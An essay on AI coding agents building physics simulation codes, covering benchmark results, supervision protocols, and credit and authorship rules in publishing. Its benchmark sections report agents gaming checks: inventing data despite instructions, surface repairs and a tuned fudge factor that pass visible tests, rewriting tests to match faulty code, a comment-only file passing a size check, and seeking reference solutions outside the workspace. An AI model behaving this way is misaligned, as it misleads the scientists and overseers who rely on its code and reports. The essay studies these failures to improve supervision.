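Newer models have replaced most of those that wrote the physics codes. CLAX, spectroxide and the FESOM2 port were written with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while Nguyen names only Sonnet and Opus, without version numbers. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. By December 2026, its strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's was GPT-6.2 Astra. If the errors that physicists caught were due to weak models, agents could soon need much less supervision.

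Nguyen thinks the supervision protocol (the tests, the shared changelog and the written rules) did more than the model's capability to make CLAX-PT trustworthy. Nguyen also doubts that scaling alone would lead an agent to question its own design.

### Separating the protocol from the model

CLAX-PT can't settle this, because one physicist applied one protocol to one project, and Nguyen doesn't compare the two models the agent ran on, Sonnet and Opus. The agent also used a fudge factor while the protocol's rule against them was in force, and it came to light only after Nguyen asked a question. This supports the value of an attentive physicist at least as much as the value of written rules.

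An experiment could separate the factors by giving an older and a newer model the same task under two protocols. The basic protocol would supply only reference tests at the fiducial point. The full one would add the changelog, varied parameters, the rule against fudge factors and a check of every tuned number at a limiting value. If $T$ is the share of runs that end in correct code, the quantity of interest is

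$$I = (T_{\rm new,\,full} - T_{\rm new,\,basic}) - (T_{\rm old,\,full} - T_{\rm old,\,basic})$$

Each bracket is the benefit of the full protocol for one model. A negative $I$ means the newer model gains less from the protocol, as one would expect if more capable models needed less supervision.

The physicist's help would have to be the same in every run, for example a fixed hint after a fixed number of sessions without progress. Another set of runs with the full rules and no physicist would show what the rules achieve alone. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote the code would then run hidden tests at other parameter values and look for constants with no source. The task would also have to be new, because CLAX-PT and the account of its bugs are public and a newer model may have learned the answers in training.

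Such an experiment would need about 80 runs per combination to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 80% at the usual statistical standards. CLAX-PT took 12 work days, so the tasks would need to be much smaller.

Several groups have tested many models on small scientific tasks without a human supervisor. None of the four tests discussed here included Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The tests can show how weaker and stronger models differ, but not how any of the five projects would have gone with a newer Claude.

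### Reproducing physics papers in March 2026

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the earliest and hardest of these tests, gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every result. Each agent tried each paper three times, and a grading agent compared its work with the physicists' code and data.

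OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest overall score, 34%. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code and 21% for the accuracy of the data. The other five combinations of model and software scored between 18% and 29% overall. No agent scored above 90% on every measure for any paper.

The best agent had the widest gap between understanding and accuracy, at 57 percentage points. GLM-5, which had the lowest overall score, had a gap of 40 points. The understanding and accuracy measures use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a stronger agent's description of a method can improve faster than its results.

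Many of the errors produced no error message. In a nuclear-structure task, the agent used a fixed force field when it should have calculated the field from the particles moving in it, repeating the calculation until the two agreed. The total binding energies and nuclear radii came out reasonably well, so the code could easily have passed a test of the total energy. But the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV.

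Some agents invented data. In one case the agent wrote most of a quantum simulation, then drew the figures from exponential curves with hard-coded decay constants, although the instructions prohibited this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of such instructions during long tasks, much as the agents on TMAP8 neglected rules in AGENTS.md.

### Repairs that pass only the visible tests

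By August 2026 newer models were available, and *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on repairs to existing scientific software. Its 119 tasks come from 98 repositories in 20 fields, including physics and astronomy. The agent can run some of the tests while it works. Hidden tests then change the problem size, the boundary conditions or the input order, and the repair succeeds only if it passes all of them.

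The researchers examined the failures by hand and assigned each one a main cause. A knowledge error means the agent had the wrong scientific concept or definition. A surface repair removes the visible symptom without fixing its cause, as the fudge factor did in CLAX-PT. An incomplete repair fixes one part of the program and leaves a related part wrong. A generalisation error means the repair works for the case shown but not for other cases governed by the same principle.

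| Model | Visible test score | Passed all hidden tests | Knowledge errors | Surface repairs | Incomplete repairs | Generalisation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 47.9% | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 42.0% | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 40.3% | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 35.3% | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1% | 31.9% | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
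| Nex N2 | 93.3% | 24.4% | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.3% | 23.5% | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.6% | 14.3% | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 |

Opus 5 and Qwen3.5 scored the same on the visible tests, so a physicist who saw only those results could not have told the two models apart. On the hidden tests, Opus 5 succeeded more than three times as often.

Opus 5 made two surface repairs, while every other model made between 12 and 15. This is encouraging because surface repairs are the category closest to the error that Nguyen had to reject. But Opus 5 made 24 knowledge errors, nearly as many as Qwen3.5's 26, although it failed far less often overall. Knowledge errors made up 41% of Opus 5's classified failures and 25% of Qwen3.5's.

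Capability alone does not explain the pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired slightly more individual hidden tests than Opus 5 but still made 13 surface repairs. Giving each failure only one label also hides some errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash has the fewest recorded generalisation errors, perhaps because the researchers had already labelled so many of its failures as incomplete repairs.

For 91 of the tasks, Xu and colleagues also tested whether scientific background information helped. The information was similar to a domain hint, except that the agent received it at the start instead of when it was stuck. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 16.5% to 23.1% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 36.3% to 31.9%. Flash solved nine tasks only with the information and three only without it, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in seven. Sol solved eight only with it and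 12 only without it, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about half the time. The results are consistent with weaker models benefiting more from a physicist's explanation, but they don't establish it.

### Wrong code that passed the agent's own tests

Agents received some tests in SWE-bench Science but wrote their own in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), which is closer to the situation in spectroxide. The paper's 17 tasks use the finite-element method, which divides an object into small pieces and approximates how each one deforms. The agent received a detailed specification but no reference results.

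Six models tried every task five times in each of two harnesses, programs that give a model its tools. SimpleAgent can only run Python and submit an answer. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, can also keep files, use a command line and browse the web. After each submission, the researchers compared the code's output with a reference program's output.

They then examined all 249 finished submissions that were wrong. The agents had tested each one in some way, but in 73% of cases the tests covered too few situations, and in 70% they checked only general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. A case can fall into several categories, and the table counts two that are especially relevant to supervision. The totals of finished submissions were calculated from the published success counts.

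| Model | Finished submissions | Wrong | Same mistake in code and test | Test changed to fit the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 164 | 19 (12%) | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 26 (16%) | 7 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 144 | 37 (26%) | 16 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 40 (29%) | 13 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 153 | 59 (39%) | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 165 | 68 (41%) | 11 | 4 |

Kimi K3 provides an example of each category. In a task on how metal hardens as it deforms, it misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed even though the code failed four of the five reference checks. In a related task, it replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty output, which made the test self-calibrated.

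The two strongest models almost never changed a test to fit the code. They also made fewer mistakes that affected both code and test, but this difference was smaller. DeepSeek V4 Flash had about three times as many wrong submissions as Opus 5 and between two and three times as many of these shared mistakes. The numbers are small, and other language models assigned the categories. Three of them judged each case but agreed completely in only 104, and a fourth decided the rest.

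One of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors was to test a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. Testing a cosmology code only at its fiducial point has the same weakness.

Even the best models were inconsistent. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the chances that three attempts drawn from them include at least one success, or consist only of successes, are

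$$1-\binom{n-c}{3}\bigg/\binom{n}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{c}{3}\bigg/\binom{n}{3}$$

Averaged over the tasks, Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had a 96.5% chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed and a 77.1% chance that all three would. For a task solved in three of five attempts, the chances for three attempts drawn from those five are 100% and 10%. The first measure is the better guide if someone can tell which of the three programs is right. Without a reference code, that may take a physicist.

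### A different procedure for the same model

The finite-element study varied both the model and the procedure, so it also comes close to the experiment that CLAX-PT lacked. In the basic condition, each model wrote its code in one go and couldn't run it. With SimpleAgent, each model could run, test and revise its code.

| Model | Correct without running code | Correct with SimpleAgent | Correct with OpenHands |
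|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

SimpleAgent added 7.1 percentage points for Opus 5 and 33.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If Opus 5 is the newer model and DeepSeek V4 Flash the older, $I$ is about −26 points, so the better procedure made up for much of the difference in capability. But GLM-5.2 and Luna were also weaker than Opus 5 and gained less than four points, so a weak model doesn't necessarily benefit from more chances to test its work. The comparison also measures the effect of tools, not of the human rules and reviews that Nguyen had in mind.

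In an exploratory extension, Hamdi and colleagues split the work between two agents. A coder wrote the program, and a tester wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve a submission. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as coder and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 92.9% of submissions were correct, compared with 88.2% when the roles were reversed. The researchers didn't run either model alone in SimpleAgent, so we don't know how much the second agent helped.

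The models that wrote the best code did not always write the best tests. Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing code, but when the researchers asked for tests separately, only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty versions. GPT-5.6 Luna was among the weaker coders but ranked third for tests, at 74.3%. A lab that switches to a stronger coding model may therefore not get better tests.

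All six wrong submissions from the better pair came from two tasks. In one, agents must produce the formulas that describe how a triangular piece of a thin plate bends. In the other, they must carry out a complete plate calculation that needs the same formulas. When the researchers supplied the formulas in another version of the plate calculation and left the rest to the agents, the pair succeeded in all five attempts. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten attempts with the formulas and in four of ten without them. On this task, a small amount of expert input at one step helped more than adding a second frontier model.

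### Fewer set-up errors, and what remains

In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), twelve models attempted 146 tasks using finished scientific programs. They worked from screenshots and controlled the mouse, the keyboard and, in most cases, a command line. Fable 5.1 scored 73.7%, Opus 5 57.9%, GPT-6 Astra 57.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 26.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna 22.6%.

Much of the difference between models comes from routine failures. The four leading models failed to deliver an answer in 1% to 25% of their runs, compared with 60% to 78% for five weaker models. In the mapping tasks, 23 of 53 failed runs went wrong at the start, mostly because the model clicked in the wrong place. Fable 5.1 and Astra had no failures of this kind.

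Their errors came later. Fable 5.1 had to align a radar image with an ordinary photograph of the same area. It matched four points and reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels at those same points. At 104 other points, the error was 216 pixels. As with the fudge factor in CLAX-PT, the agent had tested a fit on the data it used for fitting.

A stronger model can also make more subtle errors because it gets further into a task. In a task on identifying hydrogen atoms from a magnetic-resonance spectrum, seven of the twelve models never opened the data. The other five all accepted the software's automatic grouping, which merged two signals from different atoms. Astra gave the merged signal a confidence of 0.9. A count of scientific errors by model would make the seven look better, although they never got far enough to make this error.

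The results for physics simulation are more favourable. Of 336 runs across two established simulation programs, OpenFOAM and ANSYS, 143 received full marks, 157 delivered no answer, and only 22 delivered an answer with the wrong content. These programs already contain tested equations, so the agent has fewer chances to get the physics wrong than when it writes a solver itself.

Stronger models still get stuck. In a task on medical images, Opus 5 copied a missing extension into a folder it had guessed and restarted the program. The menu at step 19 showed that this hadn't worked, but Opus 5 kept trying variations of it until it reached its limit of 100 steps, restarting the program nine times in all. Astra let the program install the extension and finished in 31 steps. Opus 5 got stuck in a similar way, on a smaller scale, to the 33 sessions on CLAX-PT, where even a general prompt to reconsider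 had failed.

### Shortcuts

Some wrong results come from shortcuts rather than mistakes, such as the invented data in PRBench. One task in *OSWorld-Science* asked for a reusable statistical routine, and an automatic file-size check accepted a file that contained only comments.

The rate of such behaviour in one set of tests depends on how often the tasks offer a shortcut and on what the testers count as cheating, so a physicist couldn't treat it as the chance of a bad patch in a simulation code. Testers might not have counted the fudge factor, since the agent was open about it when asked. They wouldn't have counted the faulty cooling term in spectroxide either, because it was simply a mistake.

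The length of a project matters as well. If an agent took a shortcut in 1% of sessions, independently each time, the chance of at least one in 57 sessions would be

$$1 - 0.99^{57} \approx 44\%$$

At 5% per session it would be about 95%. Both rates are illustrative, but even a low rate per session doesn't make review unnecessary in a long project.

In preliminary runs of the finite-element study, agents using OpenHands also tried to find the reference solutions outside their workspace, so the researchers had to isolate the workspace. A team that hides some reference spectra from its agent to guard against fitted constants would need similar precautions.

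### Will the gap close?

Greater capability might remove most of the need for a physicist. The agent on CLAX-PT identified its tuned number as baseless as soon as Nguyen asked about it, so a better model might only need to run the same check without being prompted. Nguyen leaves open whether more capable models would do so.

The coder and tester pairs provide some evidence that more capable models need less supervision. Fable 5.1 wrote a program to simulate a rubber-like material, and its results matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, then moved every point on the object's boundary by the same distance. The interior should have moved with the boundary but did not, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. Schwartz had to name this kind of physical check for an earlier Claude model, but here another agent thought of it.

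The opposing view is that the gap will persist wherever nobody can check correctness automatically. An automated test can verify that a simulation code agrees with a reference, but often can't verify that the code uses the right equation. Nguyen makes a similar distinction between protein structure prediction and perturbation theory. A predicted protein structure is right if it matches the measured one, but two cosmology codes can give nearly the same numbers for different reasons.

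A task can move from one kind to the other. Astra's test of the shifted boundary turned a question about the physics into one that a program could answer. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many such checks a model can produce. The plate formulas suggest a limit, because a tester that lacks the right formula may approve the wrong one. Across both pairings, the testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

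Both views are compatible with a falling number of errors, but supervision needn't fall at the same rate. About one in nine of Opus 5's finished finite-element submissions was wrong. Because the agent had submitted the wrong ones as finished work too, a reviewer would still have to check every submission to find them.

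## Who gets credit and who is responsible

Someone has to decide whether an agent's code is fit to publish, and that person usually puts their name on the paper even if the agent wrote every line. Four questions need separate answers: who wrote the code, who had the decisive ideas, who counts as an author, and who is responsible for errors.

Credit for CLAX-PT is shared more widely than responsibility. The agent did most of the programming. Nguyen proposed the redesign of the redshift-space calculation and rejected α, a tuned number with no basis in the theory. Chudaykin and colleagues had already published the correct damping formula with CLASS-PT. Nguyen is the paper's only author and the person users would contact about an error.

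### Irreplaceability and explanatory agency

Nguyen argues that credit should depend on how hard a contribution was to replace, not on its volume. Any sufficiently capable coding agent with the same tests could have made the autonomous fixes, but no agent in the study could have supplied the redesign, the rejection of α or the idea that led to the correct formula. On this view, the physicist deserves most of the credit despite doing a small fraction of the work.

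Volume is a poor measure, because the agent would get credit for the 33 sessions it spent on a design that could not work.

Irreplaceability also has problems, because Nguyen compares the agent with every other capable agent but the physicist only with the agent in the study. Other specialists know about direction-dependent damping, so the physicist was replaceable too. Kazuyuki Akitsu, whom Nguyen thanks in the acknowledgments, co-wrote the separate JAX program for the same spectrum and could presumably have given the same hint.

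How irreplaceable a contributor is depends on who else is available. Suppose a working code needs at least one physicist and at least one agent. Credit can be divided using the Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, which is the average of what a contributor adds on joining, taken over every possible joining order. With one physicist and one agent, whoever joins second completes the team, so each gets half the credit.

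| Available | Share of each physicist | Share of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| One physicist, one agent | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One physicist, two equally good agents | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Two equally good physicists, two equally good agents | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The physicist's share of the credit rises when a second agent is available and falls when a colleague is available, although the physicist does the same work in every row. The calculation also gives a spare agent that did nothing as much credit as the agent that wrote the code.

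Better models would also change the result. If a later model generates the question of what α means without prompting, the physicist's question becomes replaceable, though what Nguyen did in April 2026 stays the same. Judging the physicist only against the agent used avoids this problem, but then a physicist who chose a weaker model would deserve more credit for the same code.

The agent also contributed more to the redesign than the list of decisive interventions shows. It had surveyed both branches of CLASS-PT without being asked, and Nguyen reports that this let it act on the hint without searching the code again. An agent that had not done the survey might have needed more help.

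Finally, the people and programs that made the contributions also judged them. Nguyen decided which interventions were decisive, and the agent reviewed the classification.

A simpler standard would credit people for the ideas that shaped the result, even if someone else could have had them. Nguyen would still get credit for the redesign.

Nguyen also argues that the agent lacked what Nguyen calls explanatory agency, the ability to ask unprompted whether the current approach is right and to defend the answer. Nguyen thinks a graduate student who found α would have become uneasy about it and eventually asked where it came from. The agent did not, so Nguyen concludes that authorship and intellectual responsibility should stay with the supervising human until agents develop this ability.

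The agent's behaviour on CLAX-PT fits the description, but no student took part, so the comparison with a student is a guess. Schwartz's particle-physics project with Claude gives mixed evidence. Schwartz had to name the standard checks for Claude and expected he would have to do much the same for a student. But he writes that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

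Schwartz instead describes the missing ability as taste, a sense of which research directions are likely to lead somewhere. He places Claude Opus 4.5 at the level of a second-year graduate student. Students at that level often become co-authors, so strictly requiring explanatory agency or taste for authorship could exclude some of them too.

Better reasoning would also not make an agent responsible for its code, though the argument implies that it could. If the agent had rejected α on its own, the code would have been more reliable, but the agent would still have had no reputation to lose if the code was wrong and no duty to correct it.

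### How the projects assign credit

In the abstract of the spectroxide paper, Baker and colleagues credit Claude Code with all the code and tests. Claude also drafted the paper from the structure, results and physical interpretation the physicists supplied. The three physicists are the only authors and call themselves "solely responsible" for the code, the physics and the claims, though they rarely read the source code.

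These statements are compatible if responsibility means a duty to deal with errors. Baker and colleagues accepted that duty in practice. For example, when a referee found defects, they had them repaired. Responsibility can also mean knowing the work well enough to vouch for it, and their claim to that is weaker. Senior scientists often vouch for code they haven't read, but usually a colleague wrote it and can explain it. No one on Baker's team had written spectroxide's solver, which helps explain why the faulty cooling term remained in the code for so long.

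The team asks outside contributors for more specific evidence. Anyone who proposes a change has to list the expected value in each test and an independent source for it, such as a formula or a published result. The discussion is public, so later users can see why the team accepted a change.

Other projects are stricter. SPECTRE's *Policy about AI-assisted contributions* bars code that is essentially the raw output of a language model, "even if it works". It also bars changes from autonomous agents unless a human author has reviewed and understood them. Much of spectroxide would probably break these rules.

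In Aether.jl, Ho records the agent's role in each commit. The message ends with a "Written-by:" line that names the model version and its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Git can show which commit last changed any line, so if users later discover that a model tends to make a certain mistake, they can find the code it wrote.

The line does not show whose idea a change was. A commit in which Ho overruled the agent's design can carry the same line as one in which the agent followed its own plan. To tell them apart, a reader has to read the log entry that the project requires with every commit.

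Bhave and colleagues use a simpler rule for the fusion code TMAP8, under which whoever directs the work is the author, however much of the code an agent wrote. The rule also affects who can verify the work, because the nuclear quality standard requires someone other than the originator to do it. If the agent counted as the originator, the developer who prompted it could approve the result as an independent reviewer.

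Bhave and colleagues also want every AI-assisted commit labeled so that people who assemble training data can filter out such code. They argue that future models may otherwise learn from subtly wrong code that earlier models wrote.

### Schwartz's attempt to name Claude as co-author

Schwartz did the particle-physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He gave Claude only text prompts, never edited a file himself and did not paste in his own calculations. He wanted to make Claude a co-author, but the preprint server arXiv forbids this because a language model cannot take responsibility, which Schwartz considers a good reason.

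Schwartz described the division of labour in the acknowledgments instead. According to them, he conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants and validated the calculations. Claude performed all the calculations and simulations, made the figures and prepared the manuscript. Schwartz takes full responsibility for the content.

Even this detailed statement seems to misattribute one step. It credits Claude with calculating the "soft function", which describes the effect of low-energy radiation. But Schwartz writes elsewhere in the account that OpenAI's GPT solved the integral for this function and that Claude incorporated the solution. The acknowledgment he quotes does not name GPT.

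The most important correction was to the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz spent hours confirming the error, then told Claude what to do in two sentences. A transcript would not show those hours of work.

Schwartz reports how long he spent supervising, unlike the physicists behind the five simulation codes. He estimates 50 to 60 hours over 270 sessions, or about 12 minutes per session. The project also produced 110 drafts and 51,248 messages. That is roughly 850 to 1,000 messages per hour of supervision, so most must have been automatic exchanges. A message count would therefore be a poor measure of how closely a human supervised the work.

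### What publishers require

Five organizations have rules that bear on such work. SciPost, the publisher of spectroxide, sets out its rules in its *Terms and Conditions*. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) covers its journals in *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) reviews research software along with short papers about it. FlowingData (2026) quotes the rules of arXiv, where physicists post most of their papers before publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives its recommendations in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*.

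| Body | Authorship | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SciPost | "Persons" who contributed significantly to both the research and the manuscript | The submitter answers for the author list |
| AAS | No AI authors | Authors disclose AI use in preparing the manuscript |
| JOSS | The submitter must be a major contributor to the software | Authors disclose AI use and keep it under human oversight |
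| arXiv | No AI authors | Each author takes full responsibility for all the content |
| ICMJE | No AI authors | Authors disclose which tool they used and why |

SciPost's terms for authors do not mention AI, though their use of the word "persons" presumably excludes agents.

The AAS guidelines, posted on 9 September 2026, are much more detailed, but they concern the manuscript and explicitly make no recommendation on using AI to write code or analyse data. An astronomer must therefore disclose having Claude translate one paragraph of a paper, but the requirement doesn't cover having Claude write the simulation behind every result. AAS does expect authors to be as open about their research tools as they normally would be, so that others can reproduce the work.

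The AAS announced that it would require a disclosure statement with all new submissions from autumn 2026. Undisclosed AI use in a manuscript counts as misrepresentation and can lead to a retraction or a ban.

Since May 2026, authors have also faced a one-year ban from arXiv if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. The Next Web reports that such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's comments left in the text. Results from a code containing α would show no such signs. The ban is aimed at authors who didn't read their own paper and would rarely affect those who read the paper but not the code.

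JOSS has changed its view of what deserves credit. It used to expect about three months of a developer's work as a sign of substantial effort. Smith (2026) explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that an agent can now sometimes do such work in three days or even three hours. Authors therefore have to show the human work, such as how they framed the problem and which design choices they made. Software developed in private also needs at least six months of public history before submission.

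Authors only have to show that they made the design decisions. They don't have to show that nobody else could have made them, which would be harder to document, even though Smith and Nguyen both speak of irreplaceable human contributions. Ho's design documents for Aether.jl would be good evidence because they include rejected alternatives.

The six-month rule is a less direct test because a program can be public for half a year without anyone improving its design, although the journal also looks for releases and public discussion of problems. rOpenSci, which also reviews research software, saw no need to change its scope and instead asks authors to be open about their use of AI (*Software Review in the Era of AI*, 2026).

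### Authorship and accountability

Publishers tie authorship to accountability because readers need someone who can explain a result and correct it. A physicist can do this years later and may lose standing if the work was careless. An agent may have no record of its earlier decisions in a later session, and the company that provides the model may have withdrawn it by then. A penalty such as a one-year ban would also not deter a model.

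The rule also makes it harder to shift blame. Schwartz warns that science would suffer if people published poor AI-generated work and then blamed the model for its errors.

This accountability is mainly scientific rather than legal. Under SciPost's terms, neither the authors nor the publisher accept legal responsibility for errors. In the spectroxide paper, being "solely responsible" therefore means that the authors answer questions, publish corrections and, if necessary, retract the paper.

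The best argument against tying authorship to accountability is that an author list should show who did the work, while a separate statement can name who is accountable. Publishers already accept some authors who cannot answer for errors. SciPost asks that deceased contributors be listed if they meet its authorship criteria. Schwartz points out that students often put their names on papers they cannot fully understand, and that everyone holds the supervisor responsible. If one accountable author is enough in these cases, a human could take responsibility for a paper that also lists an agent as an author.

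Leaving the agent out can also mislead readers, who normally assume that someone on the author list wrote the code. AAS requires authors to certify that a paper is their original work, but concedes that "original work" has become harder to define.

Both comparisons have good replies. A deceased author was accountable while doing the work, and a student can learn to explain it and will have to live with the consequences. Authorship also helps people get jobs and grants, which an agent doesn't need. Readers would learn less from "Claude" in an author list than from a statement of which version did which tasks. The objection therefore supports detailed contribution statements more strongly than it supports AI authors. Such statements would be especially useful for code, where the AAS guidelines make no recommendation.

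### What a supervision log should contain

The reliability of a contribution statement depends on the records used to write it. The changelog for CLAX-PT does not show who proposed each fix, and both CLAX-PT and spectroxide lost the transcripts that could have filled such gaps. Claude Code's default clean-up deleted the spectroxide transcripts after 30 days, before the team realised their value, so Baker and colleagues had to reconstruct the development from about 500 commits and notes made at the time.

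The loss affects even the best-documented event in CLAX-PT. Nguyen quotes the decisive question about α in two forms. One is about the derivation and requires some knowledge of the theory. The other is only whether 0.27 appears anywhere in CLASS-PT, which a text search could answer. A transcript would show what the agent received, and therefore how much physics the question supplied.

Nguyen recommends publishing a supervision log, much like a laboratory notebook, with any AI-assisted scientific software. Baker and colleagues likewise advise teams to archive transcripts from the start, and have since published records of the checks made during the journal's review. Claude wrote those records, so they are useful but not independent evidence.

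Ho's template is a good starting point. Each entry lists the prompts, model version, human interventions, tool, effort setting and files produced. To support claims about credit, an entry should also state separately who noticed the problem, who found the cause, who wrote the fix and who accepted it. Test results from before and after the change help others judge the decision. The entry should also include the time the human spent and a link to the full transcript.

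The table applies this format to the replacement of α, using Nguyen's published account. It marks the details that the account leaves out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 April 2026, 50 minutes after the commit that added α |
| Tool and model | Claude Code with Sonnet or Opus; version and effort unknown |
| Problem | α = 0.27 had no source in the theory or in CLASS-PT |
| Who noticed it | Nguyen |
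| Exact prompt | Uncertain, because the paper contains two versions |
| Who found the cause | Nguyen: the tree-level part needed direction-dependent damping |
| Who wrote the fix | Presumably the agent; three lines of code |
| Tests before the change | All nine spectra passed |
| Tests after the change | All nine spectra passed |
| Other evidence | With α = 0, errors in real space rose above 1% |
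| Reason for accepting the fix | The new formula follows from the theory and has no tuned number |
| Human time | Unknown |
| Full transcript | Lost |

The test results are the same before and after, so a log of test results alone would not show the reason for the change. The person who rejected the first version has to give it.

Someone should write the entry on the same day, while the details are fresh. An agent can draft it, but the physicist should check who gets credit for each step, because AI-written summaries can obscure how the agent reached its decisions. Bhave and colleagues suggest compressing the raw files of older sessions to save space.

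Even a complete transcript misses ideas that arose outside the session. A physicist may get the decisive hint from a colleague over lunch and then type it in as a prompt. Readers of the log would credit the physicist unless the entry names the colleague.
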